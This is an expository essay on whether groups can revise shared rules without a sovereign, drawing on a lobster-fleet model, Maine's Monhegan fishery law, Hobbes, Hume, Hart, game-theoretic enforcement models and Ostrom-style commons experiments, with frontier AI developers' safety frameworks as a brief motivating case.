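# Changing shared rules without a sovereign: voluntary bodies, polycentric systems and frontier AI safety norms

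## What it takes to change a shared rule

People who share rules sometimes need to change them, and often no authority can impose the change. This is true of fishing crews who share a fishing ground, engineers who maintain the internet's protocols, firms in a trade association and states that have signed a treaty. The best-known reason to doubt that such groups can change their rules is Thomas Hobbes's seventeenth-century claim that promises do not bind without an authority able to use force. Whether they can now matters in practice to the companies that build advanced AI, which have written safety rules for themselves and have to revise them as the technology changes.

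### Ten boats and a closing date

Suppose ten boats fish for lobster off one island, and by custom they all stop on 31 May. The owners now think 15 May would be better, because lobsters left in the water would grow and breed. A boat that stops two weeks early gives up $3,000 of catch, but adds $500 to the later catch of every boat in the fleet, including its own. If all ten stop early, each owner gets back $5,000 and ends up $2,000 a year better off. An owner who stops early alone gets back only $500, and so loses $2,500.

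To move the date, the owners have to agree on a new one, switch in the same year, and keep to it after that.

Agreeing is harder than the shared gain suggests, because 15 May is only one of many dates that would be better than 31 May. An owner whose grounds fish best in late May would prefer 22 May. If that week is worth $500 a year to this owner and the date will stand for twenty years, the later date is worth $10,000, while holding up the whole deal for one season costs about $2,000, so holding out may well be worth it. The political scientist James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled cooperation between states in much this way, as a bargain over terms followed by a long phase of enforcing them. In his model, a long shared future strengthens the threat of retaliation that deters cheating later, but it also gives each side more reason to delay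 agreement in the hope of better terms.

Once the fleet has settled on 15 May, each owner wants to know who else will actually stop this year. If six boats stop and four keep fishing, the six just break even, but if only five stop, those five lose money. An owner can guard against that loss by promising to stop only if six named neighbours stop too. A promise to follow a rule only if named others do is called a conditional commitment.

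For some rules, nearly all the difficulty lies in getting everyone to switch. Crews that have all moved to a new radio channel, for example, have no reason to return to the old one. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (Snidal, 1985) showed that such problems can behave very differently from those in which each party gains by cheating.

The closing date does reward cheating. If nine boats tie up on 15 May, the tenth can keep fishing and earn $4,500 instead of $2,000. Every owner faces that temptation every May. The standard model is the prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by cheating whatever the others do, though all do better if nobody cheats. Repetition can make honesty the better choice. If the other nine would respond to one violation by going back to 31 May for good, the cheat would earn $4,500 once and nothing afterwards,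 while honesty would earn $2,000 every year. If a dollar next year is worth *d* dollars to the owner today, honesty is at least as profitable when 2,000/(1 − *d*) is at least 4,500, or when *d* is at least about 0.56. Most people value next year's dollar well above that.

The calculation assumes that somebody notices the cheat, and that nine owners will give up their own gains to punish one. Real users seem not to punish this way. The political economist Elinor Ostrom (2010), in *Beyond Markets and States*, reported that her team's review of fisheries and irrigation systems found no group that used such all-or-nothing punishment. In the systems that lasted, penalties tended to start very low and rise for repeat offenders.

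### Keeping a rule and revising it

Hobbes's argument makes it hard to explain how a fleet with no warden and no statute could have ended its season on 31 May every year for fifty years. That record does not show that the fleet could change the date, however. The old rule holds because each owner expects the others to follow it and to act against anyone who does not. Those expectations are about 31 May, and they do not support a 15 May rule until everyone's expectations have changed together.

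Good enforcement can even get in the way of change, so a group that polices its rules well may be bad at revising them. If the fleet wanted to extend its season to 15 June, the first boat out in June would look exactly like a cheat under the old rule, and good enforcers would send it back to harbour.

Much of the evidence offered for revision without a sovereign shows only that a group kept an existing rule. Ostrom (1990), in *Analyzing Institutional Change*, acknowledges this limit. Swiss alpine meadows, Japanese mountain commons and Spanish irrigation communities show that users can govern a shared resource for very long periods, but nobody knows who originally proposed the rules, who opposed them, "or anything about the process of change itself". Ordinary terms for self-rule make it easy to confuse keeping rules with changing them. Tarko, in *Self-Governance As Co-Production of Rules*,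 defines self-governance partly as a community's capacity to live under rules of its own choice, but a community that lives well under its rules may still be poor at choosing them.

Monhegan, a small island off the coast of Maine, is a real counterpart to the ten boats. According to New England's *Trap Day on Monhegan*, its lobstermen long ago took the initiative to ban the catching of small lobsters, and then agreed among themselves how many people could fish there and how many traps each could set. In the 1990s, however, the state legislature wrote the island's fishing season into law.

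By 2007 the fishers wanted to start earlier in the autumn, when lobsters were plentiful, because winter prices no longer made up for missing the autumn catch. One of them, Matt Weber, said in MLCA's *Longer season, additional licenses may help Monhegan Island* (2012), an article from a Maine lobstermen's organisation, that "what had traditionally worked out here wasn't working." Agreement among themselves was no longer enough, so they petitioned the state. Its Department of Marine Resources could not change lobster rules on economic grounds, so it asked them to give up some traps, as a conservation measure, in exchange for a longer season. The Maine Legislature's *An Act To Provide Flexibility within the Monhegan Lobster Conservation Area* then moved the earliest opening from 1 December to 1 October, replaced a season of 180 consecutive days with one of up to 250, and capped traps at 475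 per fisher.

The fishing community on Monhegan has made its own rules. The 2007 revision is not evidence that such a community can change a rule without a sovereign, because a legislature decided on the fishers' proposal.

### Sovereigns, voluntary bodies and regimes

A sovereign is a single authority that can make rules for everyone in its domain and enforce them by force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines sovereignty at its core as supreme authority within a territory, and distinguishes authority, the right to command and be obeyed, from the mere power to coerce. An authority can be supreme in some matters and not in others. Maine's government acts as the sovereign for Monhegan's lobster season, although it is subject to federal law in many other matters. Countries have no sovereign above them to govern their dealings with one another, a condition that scholars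 of international relations call anarchy.

State backing means a law, a court or a credible threat of regulation that makes a voluntary arrangement risky to ignore. It is weaker than rule by a sovereign. Even an industry code that looks like pure self-rule may have state backing, if the government would have acted had the industry not written it.

A voluntary body is an organisation that members may join or leave freely and that has no legal power over them. It can still impose sanctions, which are penalties for breaking a rule, such as a fine, exclusion or a damaged reputation. Members who dislike a rule can exit, which means leaving the group or its rules, alone or with other dissenters. Exit usually has disadvantages, and their severity affects how much a majority can demand. For example, under the 2007 act, a Monhegan fisher who had caught lobsters there in five seasons could move to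 the surrounding fishing zone without joining its waiting list, while anyone with a shorter record had to join it.

A decision rule is the share or kind of agreement that a change needs, such as unanimity or two thirds. It is part of what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called a rule of change, which sets out who may alter the other rules and how. Small differences in wording can change how many people must agree. Under the Maine Legislature's *Closed and open seasons; trap limit*, the state's fisheries commissioner must find out which season two thirds of Monhegan's registered fishers prefer before setting or amending the season, and may reject their preference as unreasonable. The Code of Maine Rules requires two thirds of the registrants who vote in a poll. If nine of twelve registered fishers vote, six are enough under that wording, whereas two thirds of all registrants would be eight.

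A polycentric system has several decision-making centres that are formally independent but take account of one another, with no single body in charge of the rules. Elinor Ostrom traces the idea to a 1961 article on American metropolitan areas by Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, who asked whether a patchwork of local agencies was chaos or a workable order. They treated whether such centres form a system as a question of fact, to be settled case by case.

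Scholars usually analyse shared rules between states as international regimes. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) defines a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which the expectations of states and other actors converge in some area, such as trade. Principles are beliefs about how the world works and what is right, and norms are general rights and obligations. On this account, altering only the rules or procedures is a change within the regime, while abandoning the principles or norms replaces or ends it. If practice drifts away from the unamended text, the regime has weakened.

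The parties may disagree about which of these has happened. When the GATT, the world trade agreement of the time, was amended to allow special treatment for poorer countries, industrial states treated the change as a temporary departure from equal treatment, while speakers for the poorer countries saw a new principle of redistribution. Nothing in the amendment's text could settle which view was right.

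Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a handful of companies build. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A company can write and revise its own framework alone, so the framework becomes a shared rule only to the extent that rivals adopt similar terms and expect one another to keep them. Because the models' capabilities change quickly, the rules about them need revising far more often than the closing date of a fishing season.

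### Questions and measures for comparing cases

Six questions make it possible to compare a lobster fleet with a treaty or an AI company. The answers for the Monhegan fleet come from Maine's statutes and code of rules.

| Question | Monhegan's season and trap limit |
|---|---|
| Who may propose a change? | For the season, a local committee, in writing, by 1 August |
| How much agreement does it need? | For the season, two thirds of the registered fishers who vote, then the commissioner's approval |
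| What happens to those who refuse? | The rules bind them anyway; the 2007 act set terms for leaving the area |
| Who checks compliance? | The state issues a limited number of trap tags, and the local committee may have to vouch for claims that tags were lost |
| Who punishes? | The state, since fishing out of season is unlawful |
| What state backing exists? | A statute fixes the outer limits of the season and the number of traps |

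The third question needs the most care. A group may bind the members it has outvoted, let them leave, or let them stay and ignore the change. If it lets them ignore the change, it has adopted a new text without changing much. The fourth and fifth questions are separate because the people who can see a breach often can't act on it. For example, a neighbour may see a boat out in June but have no power to fine its owner.

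To judge whether a revision succeeded, it helps to ask how long it took, whether it tightened or loosened the rule, and whether anyone changed their behaviour.

The time a rule change takes is measured from the first formal proposal to the day members start following the new rule. Monhegan's fishers petitioned for new dates in 2007, and the act took effect on 4 June of that year. Raising the trap limit took much longer. The commissioner set it at 300, and the fishers went to the state capital every winter to ask for more. MLCA reports that they got 400 in 2012, after a change of commissioner, and only by joining a state programme that opened the island to five more licence holders. The same dozen or so people, dealing with the same department, needed a few months for the first change and about five years for the second.

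Loosening a shared rule is usually easier than tightening it. Members who gain at once from a looser rule need no policing to adopt it, so when a group loosens its rules quickly, that is weak evidence that it can make harder changes. Sometimes the direction of a change is clear only after a calculation. Monhegan's 2007 changes lengthened the fishing season but tightened the overall limit by about 30 percent, measured in trap-days. Before 2007, a fisher could set up to 600 traps for 180 days, or 108,000 trap-days a year. Afterwards, the limit was 300 traps for 250 days, or 75,000 trap-days.

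Behaviour is the hardest of the three to interpret. Carl Wilson, a lobster scientist at the department, credited the new season and trap limit with a rise in landings of around 70 percent, though by 2009, after the economic downturn, the results were "not so good". Even when conduct clearly changes, the rule may not be the cause. Krasner reports the objection of Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy, that such arrangements give way whenever bargaining power or perceived interests shift. If so, the rule explains little of the conduct beyond what those interests already explain. A fair test is whether members do something they would otherwise have avoided. Monhegan's fishers wanted to fish in October anyway, so their fishing that month is almost no evidence of the rule's effect. Working with 300 traps when the old limit was 600 was a real sacrifice, and a state official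 held them to it.

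## Whether rule change needs a coercive authority: the arguments

### Hobbes on promises and reform

In Part II of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) argued that people need a sovereign because their passions incline them to partiality, pride and revenge, so an agreement to deal justly has no force unless some power frightens everyone into keeping it. "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words," he wrote. He did not blame people for acting this way, since he held that they may lawfully rely on their own strength where no power protects them.

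The same chapter has a second argument, about judgement, which bears more directly on changing rules. Even people who want to cooperate disagree about how best to use their combined strength, and they get in one another's way if each follows a private opinion. Hobbes asked why bees and ants can live together without a ruler. Part of his answer was that they find no fault with how their common business runs, whereas many people think they could govern better than those in charge, and they "strive to reforme and innovate, one this way, another that way", until the quarrel becomes a civil war. On this view, a proposal to improve a shared rule can endanger the group even when everybody means well.

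Hobbes's remedy was for everyone to hand over the right of governing themselves to one man or one assembly, on condition that everyone else did the same. This sovereign then uses force to make people keep their promises, and settles disagreements by deciding for everyone. The argument applies to an assembly that decides by majority as well as to a monarch.

An old objection to this argument is that people must make the covenant that creates the sovereign before there is a sovereign to enforce it. That covenant is a conditional commitment, like the lobster owner's promise to stop fishing if six neighbours stop too. Either such promises are only words, and people cannot create a sovereign by agreement, or people can make at least one enormous rule change without one. A follower of Hobbes could reply that the founding creates its own enforcement as soon as it succeeds, whereas an early closing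 date requires restraint every May. That reply seems fair, but the whole case for a sovereign then depends on whether people keep rules that nobody forces them to keep.

David Hume thought that shared rules often arise without a coercive authority. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he described two men who row a boat together without having promised each other anything, each rowing because the other does. He thought respect for property developed similarly, as people slowly learned from experience that they each gained by leaving others' possessions alone, provided the others did the same. He called such an arrangement a convention.

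Hume thought conventions had limits. He observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each knows the other's mind and sees that the project will fail if either stops work. A thousand people need a government to do the same, since they will struggle to agree on a plan and each will try to leave the work to the rest. Hume's answer to Hobbes therefore works best in small groups, and it works slowly. A fleet may learn from fifty years of experience to stop on 31 May, but that doesn't help owners who want a different date next spring.

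### When breaking a rule pays

Game theory makes Hume's reply more exact. Let *g* be what a member gains by breaking the rule once, and let ℓ be what the member loses in every later period because the others shut the cheat out. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the member puts on the next period compared with this one. The member complies if

*g* ≤ δℓ/(1 − δ).

The right-hand side adds up all the later losses, δℓ + δ²ℓ + δ³ℓ and so on. Rearranging gives δ ≥ *g*/(*g* + ℓ). With a gain from cheating of $2,500 and a yearly loss of $2,000, the fleet's threshold is 0.56.

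An example with invented numbers shows why a group may keep one rule but not a stricter one. Suppose a member gains 10 by cheating and then loses 2 in each later period by being excluded. Members will keep the rule only if their discount factor, δ, is at least 10/12, or about 0.83. If the group then adopts a stricter rule that requires a bigger sacrifice, the gain from cheating might rise to 18 and the threshold to 18/20, or 0.90. Members whose δ is 0.85 would have kept the old rule indefinitely but will break the new one at the first opportunity, even though they are no less honest or patient than before.

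The group could make up the difference by increasing the loss from exclusion. At a δ of 0.85, a loss of about 3.2 per period would be enough to sustain the stricter rule. Sometimes the loss grows without any effort by the group, because a stricter rule makes membership more valuable. Slow detection makes a rule harder to sustain. If a cheat can break the original rule for two periods before anyone notices, the threshold rises from 0.83 to 0.91, a larger increase than the stricter rule caused.

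The condition assumes that the others really will shut the cheat out. Hobbes would give that job to a specialist, but the specialist needs a motive too. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2020) models a group whose members give something up to benefit one another, first with no enforcer and then with one member excused from production in order to punish shirkers. Punishing leaves the enforcer worse off in the short run, so the enforcer does it only because everyone will stop cooperating if an offence goes unpunished. The largest loss the enforcer will accept to carry out a punishment equals δ/(1 − δ) times the benefit that the enforcer draws from the others' cooperation each period. The enforcer therefore faces the same kind of condition as everybody else, backed by the same threat to withdraw cooperation that Hume's neighbours use on each other.

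Coercive enforcement can still be useful. Acemoglu and Wolitzky found that a group gains from appointing an enforcer when its members are patient, when it is large, or when punishment hurts offenders a lot relative to the burden of carrying it out. A small, impatient group with weak punishments does better if everyone keeps working instead. They also found that a group with an effective enforcer should not boycott offenders as well, because a boycott would reduce the cooperation that rewards the enforcer for acting, and the enforcer would then punish less. The model leaves out the danger that enforcers will use their power to rob the people they protect. It also keeps the rule fixed, so its findings support using a specialist enforcer to uphold rules but don't address changing them.

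### Hart's rule of change

A group could meet the compliance condition and still have no way to change its rules. Hart (1961), in *The Concept of Law*, imagined a society that has only rules of conduct, such as rules against violence and theft, with no legislature, courts or officials. He thought a small, close-knit community in a stable environment could live like this. Its rules would be static, however, because nobody could deliberately change them. A new duty could appear only gradually, as an optional practice became usual and then compulsory. An old duty could disappear only as people first tolerated breaches and then stopped noticing them.

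Hart's remedy was a rule of change. He said explicitly that legislation should be understood through such rules, not as orders backed by threats. A rule of change confers a power to amend rules, which is different from a power to hurt people. The members of a chess federation can accept that its congress may change the rules of chess without supposing that it will use force against them.

Hart also thought that having no one to settle whether a person has broken a rule was a much more serious defect than having no official punishment. The history of law suggested to him that many societies had fixed the first defect long before the second, but he gave little evidence for this historical claim in the chapter. The rest of the story is not meant as history. Gardner (2013), in *Why Law Might Emerge*, describes it as a fable that shows what a legal system contains, whether or not any legal system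 began that way.

Hart's account also reverses part of Hobbes's argument. A lawmaker needs some rule that says whose word counts as law. Payandeh (2010) sets out the point in *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart*. If people merely have a habit of obeying one king, nothing explains why his successor may legislate on the first day of the reign, or why the old king's laws remain in force after his death. The rule that authorizes a lawmaker may in turn depend on another rule. Gardner explains that Hart stopped this regress with custom, since the top rule exists because officials accept and use it in practice. So even a sovereign's power to change rules rests on something like one of Hume's conventions.

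International law is an obvious test of whether rules need a coercive authority. Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that there is no law where there is no common power, which would seem to leave states without any. Hart thought it was enough for law that states treat their rules as binding and press one another to keep them. But he also thought international law lacked a legislature, courts that states must answer to and organised sanctions, and he called it "not a system but a set of rules".

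Payandeh objects that Hart looked for institutions that resemble a state's, when he should have asked whether anything performs the same functions. States now draft treaties in standing forums, often by majority vote or consensus, but each state must still ratify the result. The UN Security Council has issued general rules that bind nearly every country, including in its 2001 resolution on terrorism and its 2004 resolution on weapons of mass destruction. But the Council is a central body, and five of its members hold a veto, so the resolutions are stronger evidence against Hart than against Hobbes.

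Lefkowitz (2017), in *What Makes a Social Order Primitive?*, defends Hart with a different reading. On this reading, international law mainly lacks a division of labour, in which particular people identify, alter and enforce the law for everyone. States can change their own obligations, but nobody has the job of changing the obligations of all. EJIL: Talk!'s *International Law* offers a thought experiment in which all states accept that any treaty ratified by two thirds of them binds the rest. They would then have a rule of change, and general legislation, without a standing legislature. The example at least shows that a rule of change does not require a ruler. States have not accepted this two-thirds rule in general, although some treaties contain procedures that go part of the way.

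### A judge with no police

Hart's rule of change leaves open who would punish breaches of the new rule if no state did. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, built a model to show that private parties could. In the model, one seller deals repeatedly with two buyers. The buyers pay in advance, and the seller can then save money by delivering something worse than promised. No court can punish the seller for this, and the buyers can respond only by refusing to buy next time.

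One buyer staying away is not enough. Suppose, as an illustration, that the price is $100, proper delivery costs the seller $55, and the seller values next period's money at 0.9 of today's. Cheating one buyer saves $55. If only that buyer boycotts the seller next period, the seller loses a profit of $45, worth $40.50 today, and cheating pays. If both buyers boycott, the loss is worth $81 and cheating does not pay. More generally, with price *P* and delivery cost *c*, it takes exactly two boycotters to deter the seller when

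δ*P*/(1 + δ) < *c* < 2δ*P*/(1 + 2δ).

At a price of $100 this covers delivery costs between about $47 and $64.

The buyers therefore have to act together, but they do not agree on what counts as cheating. A buyer that keeps almost no stock may regard a delivery two days late as a serious breach, while a buyer with a full warehouse would hardly notice. Neither buyer can predict what the other will object to, and neither can the seller, so a plan to boycott whenever either buyer feels wronged would not deter the seller from cheating.

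Hadfield and Weingast propose an institution that publicly classifies conduct. They call its system of reasoning a common logic, and their examples range from village elders and rabbinical teachings to the United States Supreme Court. In their model, which has one seller and two buyers, the institution has no power to punish. A buyer who feels wronged complains, and the institution announces whether the seller's conduct was wrongful. If it was, both buyers boycott the seller for one period.

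In the model, the second buyer joins a boycott over a past wrong done to somebody else because joining shows that it still supports the institution. Each buyer supports the institution only as long as the rulings match that buyer's own idea of wrongdoing often enough, and nobody else can see whether they still do. If one buyer keeps trading after a ruling, the other buyer and the seller conclude that this buyer has given up on the system. The seller then has nothing to fear and cheats both buyers from then on. A buyer who joins the boycott gives up one period's profit to prevent this.

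People may have good reason to uphold a set of rules they think mostly mistaken. Suppose the goods are worth $130 to a buyer, and an undeterred seller would cheat that buyer one time in ten. A period's trade is then worth $17 on average, which the buyer gives up by boycotting. If the institution recognised every wrong the buyer cared about, deterrence would be worth $13 a period, or $117 today for all later periods combined. The boycott is therefore worthwhile if the institution recognises at least about 15 percent of those wrongs, or somewhat more if the buyer doubts that the other buyer will join in.

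It would be hard to deny that this institution is a central authority in matters of judgement, since the model requires a single arbiter whose answer everyone accepts.

That accepts Hobbes's argument that people need a common judge, but rejects his argument that the judge needs coercive force. The arbiter's authority is much weaker than a sovereign's. A ruling has effect only if both buyers act on it, so each of them has something like a veto. A third buyer whose boycott was not needed would have no veto, and the institution could ignore that buyer's complaints without weakening the system.

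The veto limits how far the institution can revise its rules. It can deliberately announce a new classification, which is not possible under Hume's conventions. But if a revision cut the share of wrongs it recognised, among those one buyer cared about, from 40 percent to 10 percent, that buyer would stop boycotting and the system would collapse, although nobody had voted against the change. Frequent large revisions would also do damage, because buyers rely on past rulings to predict later ones. Hadfield and Weingast do not explain how such an institution arises or how people choose among rival candidates, which they leave for later work. They show that deliberately chosen rules can survive on private punishment alone, once people already look to the same judge.

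### The Law Merchant

They count the medieval Law Merchant among their examples. On a popular account, this was a body of commercial custom that traders developed and enforced among themselves. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast, 1990) models how it could have worked at the Champagne fairs, the great markets of twelfth- and thirteenth-century France.

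Traders in their model meet a new partner every time, so a victim of fraud cannot retaliate. A private judge keeps records of unpaid judgments, and before a deal each trader can pay a small fee to check whether the other has one. Only traders who paid the fee can bring a case if they are cheated, which gives them a reason to keep paying. The judge can award damages but cannot collect them. A cheat who refuses to pay goes on the record, and later partners who check will not trade honestly with that person. If the fees are low enough and the traders patient enough, honesty is stable. The model assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as cheating, an assumption that Hadfield and Weingast dropped.

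Historians have seriously questioned whether anything like this took place. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that the counts of Champagne protected travelling merchants and that public officials ran courts at the fairs and enforced contracts. Stephen Sachs (2006), in *From St. Ives to Cyberspace*, studied the records of an English fair and found that its court belonged to the local abbot and applied largely local rules. These findings don't refute the model's logic, which never depended on medieval history, but they remove the main historical example of long-distance trade running on private judgments alone. Even the popular account explains little about how merchants would have changed a rule that some of them wanted to keep.

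### One stabilising power

Hobbes thought kingdoms behaved towards one another much as families had done before there were kings. Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian, gave the best-known modern argument that relations between states need a single leading power. *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis* (Eichengreen, 1996) calls him the father of the theory of hegemonic stability and cites *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973) as its fullest statement. Kindleberger held that for the world economy to be stable, "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer," a line that *A Really Big Question* (Cohen, 2008) quotes at the head of a chapter.

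Kindleberger argued that the Great Depression became so deep and lasted so long because Britain could no longer steady the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. Steadying it meant keeping a market open for goods that nobody else would buy, lending abroad when others had stopped, and supplying cash in a panic. In his account, the stabilising country pays for something that every country needs and no smaller country would provide, without coercing anyone. If he was right, a group may need a rich member more than one that can force the others to comply.

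Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, defined hegemony more strictly, as the ability to make and enforce the rules of the world economy. He argued that the United States had lost that ability and that cooperation could continue anyway. Regimes give states information about one another's conduct. They also make further deals easier, because states bargain over many issues in one place and can trade a concession on one for a gain on another. A government that wants to raise a tariff must expect the other members to retaliate. States may therefore have good reason to maintain a regime they could no longer create.

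This counters the prediction that regimes collapse when the dominant state loses its power. It does less to show that states could have created them without one, and Keohane, in *After Hegemony*, accepts that the economic regimes of the time developed under American leadership after the Second World War. His argument has mixed implications for revising rules. A standing forum makes amendments easier to negotiate, but a state that does well under the existing text can also use the forum to block them, and there may be no dominant member left to offer it inducements to agree.

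### Agreeing on the new rule

In *Reformulating the Commons* (2000), Ostrom gives a condition for rule change among people who share a resource. Each user compares the expected gain from a new rule with three costs: the time and effort of negotiating it, the short-term cost of switching to new ways of working, and the long-term cost of monitoring and upkeep. Change becomes possible when the gain exceeds the combined costs for enough users to form a winning coalition under the group's decision rule.

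Suppose, again with invented figures, that seven of the ten lobster boat owners each expect the earlier closing date to bring them $10,000 over five years. The other three have good grounds in late May and each expect only $5,000. Each owner's costs are $1,500 for negotiating, $1,000 for switching and $4,000 for monitoring, or $6,500 in total. The seven therefore gain $3,500 each, and the other three lose $1,500 each. The change passes under a two-thirds rule but fails under unanimity unless the seven pay the three at least $4,500 in total, which they could easily afford from their combined gain of $24,500.

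The decision rule therefore matters a great deal, and James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962), in *The Calculus of Consent*, asked how a group should choose one. They weighed two costs. A member may be outvoted and have to live with a harmful decision, and this cost falls as the required share rises, reaching zero at unanimity. The cost of reaching a decision rises with the required share, and it rises steeply near the end, because each remaining member can demand a high price for agreeing. The best decision rule is the one that makes the sum smallest. These figures, also invented, show the pattern for a group of ten:

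| Votes needed | Expected cost of being outvoted | Cost of deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| 8 of 10 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

On this reasoning, a group should require wide agreement for changes that could ruin a member and much less for changes where nobody minds being outvoted, so nothing favours a bare majority in particular. Buchanan and Tullock wanted members to choose the decision rule itself unanimously. They thought unanimity was easier to reach at that stage because members do not yet know which later votes they will lose.

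They were writing mainly about citizens of a state, who have to obey when they lose a vote, but the three lobster owners don't have to. If those three keep fishing through May, each of the seven who stopped makes $500 a year instead of $2,000. That comes to $2,500 over five years, which no longer covers the $6,500 the change costs each of them. The seven should therefore not vote for the earlier date unless they can get the other three to keep to it.

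## Common resources: laboratory groups and California groundwater users

The seven owners who want an earlier closing date need a way to get the other three to keep to it, and Hobbes thought a promise would not be enough. Researchers have tested this by giving small groups a shared resource they could overuse, with real money at stake, and letting them talk, fine one another or choose their own rules.

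### A fishery made of tokens

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports the best-known of these experiments. In each round, eight people at computer terminals each received 10 or 25 tokens and privately divided them between two investments. One paid a fixed five cents a token. The other worked like a fishery. It paid well when the group invested little, but the return per token fell as the group invested more.

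According to Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, the group in this game earns the most if it puts a total of 36 tokens into the shared resource. If all eight members consider only their own earnings, each puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own investment. It yields 39 percent of the maximum.

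Both benchmarks fit a resource whose surplus over the wage is proportional to *X*(72 − *X*), where *X* is the total number of tokens the group puts in. The formula gives 1,296 at 36 tokens, 512 at 64 and zero at 72. Past 72, the group would earn more by leaving the resource alone. A group with 10 tokens each can't go far past that point because it has only 80 in total, but a group with 25 each has 200 and can lose much more.

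Larger endowments also make cheating more tempting. Suppose all eight people agree to put in 4.5 tokens each. Someone with 25 tokens does best by putting in about 20 instead, which multiplies their own surplus by 2.5 and cuts everyone else's by more than 40 percent. Someone with only 10 tokens can almost double their own surplus by cheating, and the others lose about 15 percent.

### Talk and fines

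Some groups could talk face to face, once or before every round, and then invested privately at their terminals. Nobody enforced their agreements. Standard theory predicts that such talk makes no difference, since breaking a promise carries no penalty. In other groups, members could pay a fee to fine another member, whom they knew only by a computer number. Theory predicts that nobody will do this, because the punisher pays the whole fee while everyone shares the benefit.

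Ostrom reports these average results for the 25-token game, as percentages of the maximum yield:

| Condition | Yield | Yield after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21 | 21 |
| One discussion | 55 | 55 |
| Discussion before every round | 73 | 73 |
| Fines only | 37 | 9 |
| One discussion, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85 | 67 |
| Discussion, with fines the group voted for | 93 | 90 |

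Talk alone more than tripled the yield when groups could repeat it. With 10 tokens each, groups that could talk repeatedly reached 99 percent.

Talk seems to have helped not only by letting people work out the best plan, but also by letting them make promises and complain when someone broke them. In an experiment Ostrom cites, Moir simply told the players which joint strategy would earn the most, and their behaviour changed for just one round. Players in the talking groups learned only the total investment, so they had to scold an offender they couldn't identify. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, quotes one player's complaint that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". Offenders tended to return to the promised level after such complaints.

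When players could not talk, fines left groups worse off than having no fines. Players fined each other far more than theory predicts. They mostly fined heavy investors, but some apparently fined light investors in revenge for earlier fines. Imposed fines combined with one discussion still produced a lower net yield than repeated discussion.

*Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* describes a later experiment in which fines had even less effect. Peer punishment raised neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not the players could also make agreements. Agreements alone worked significantly better. The laboratory evidence for agreements is therefore much stronger than the evidence for peer punishment.

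Ostrom describes a similar result from outside universities, in an experiment that Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis ran with Colombian villagers who depended on local resources. In five villages, the players could talk to each other. In five others, the experimenters imposed the best possible limit on time spent in the forest, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a penalty for anyone over the limit. The villagers under the imposed limit took more from the forest than those who could only talk. This is evidence against weakly enforced outside rules, but a sovereign with stronger enforcement might have done better.

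### Groups that chose their own punishments

The experiment in the last row of the table comes closest to a group changing its own rules. The experimenters brought back people who had already played and let them decide whether to have fines, how large the fines should be and how much each person should invest. Four of the six groups adopted fines, and their members broke the agreement only 4 percent of the time. The two groups that declined earned 56 percent of the maximum, and their members defected 42 percent of the time.

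After subtracting fees and fines, the groups that chose their own fines had yields 23 percentage points higher than the groups with imposed fines. Most of that gap came from punishing less, since fees and fines used up 3 points of yield in the groups that chose their own fines and 18 points in the groups with imposed fines.

People may obey rules better when they choose them, but six groups are very few, and the four that adopted fines may have been more cooperative to begin with. Their members were also more experienced. Although the groups chose their own rules, the experimenters enforced them by deducting every fine from the offender's earnings, so nobody could refuse to pay.

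In *Who to punish?* (2009), Ertan, Page and Putterman had groups play a game in which each person could contribute to a common fund, and let them vote repeatedly on whom their members could punish. In 160 votes, no group allowed unrestricted punishment or the punishment of high contributors. Groups were reluctant to allow any punishment at first but gradually came to allow it against low contributors. An earlier version of the study, *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?* (2005), reports that a minority of groups never allowed any punishment.

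This counts as revision because the same people voted on the same question again after seeing how the old rule had worked. They never allowed high contributors to be punished, which also ruled out the kind of revenge that a few players seem to have taken in the earlier experiment. But the experimenters wrote the list of options, and the computer enforced the result on the players who lost the vote.

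### Changing rules by changing groups

People can also change the rules they live under without a vote, by moving. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested this in an experiment published in *Science* in 2006. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), by Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, describes the experiment's design and reports a repeat with many more people.

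Twelve people played 30 rounds, each choosing one of two communities at the start of every round. In both communities, each member received 20 tokens and decided how many to give to a common project. The experimenters multiplied the gifts by 1.6 and divided the result equally among that community's members. If all twelve joined one community and gave everything, each got back 32 tokens. But each token given there returned only about 0.13 to the giver, so members always earned more by keeping their tokens. In one of the communities, members could then spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

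Many people at first avoided the community with punishments, as Giberson notes in *Punish or Perish?*, a blog post about the study. By the last round, 93 percent had joined it. Its members gave 19.3 of their 20 tokens on average, while the few people left in the other community gave 3.2.

The original study had only 84 participants. Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories, and the results from five of them met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64 percent of people chose punishment by the end. In Oxford and Warsaw, people who chose it did not earn significantly more than those who didn't.

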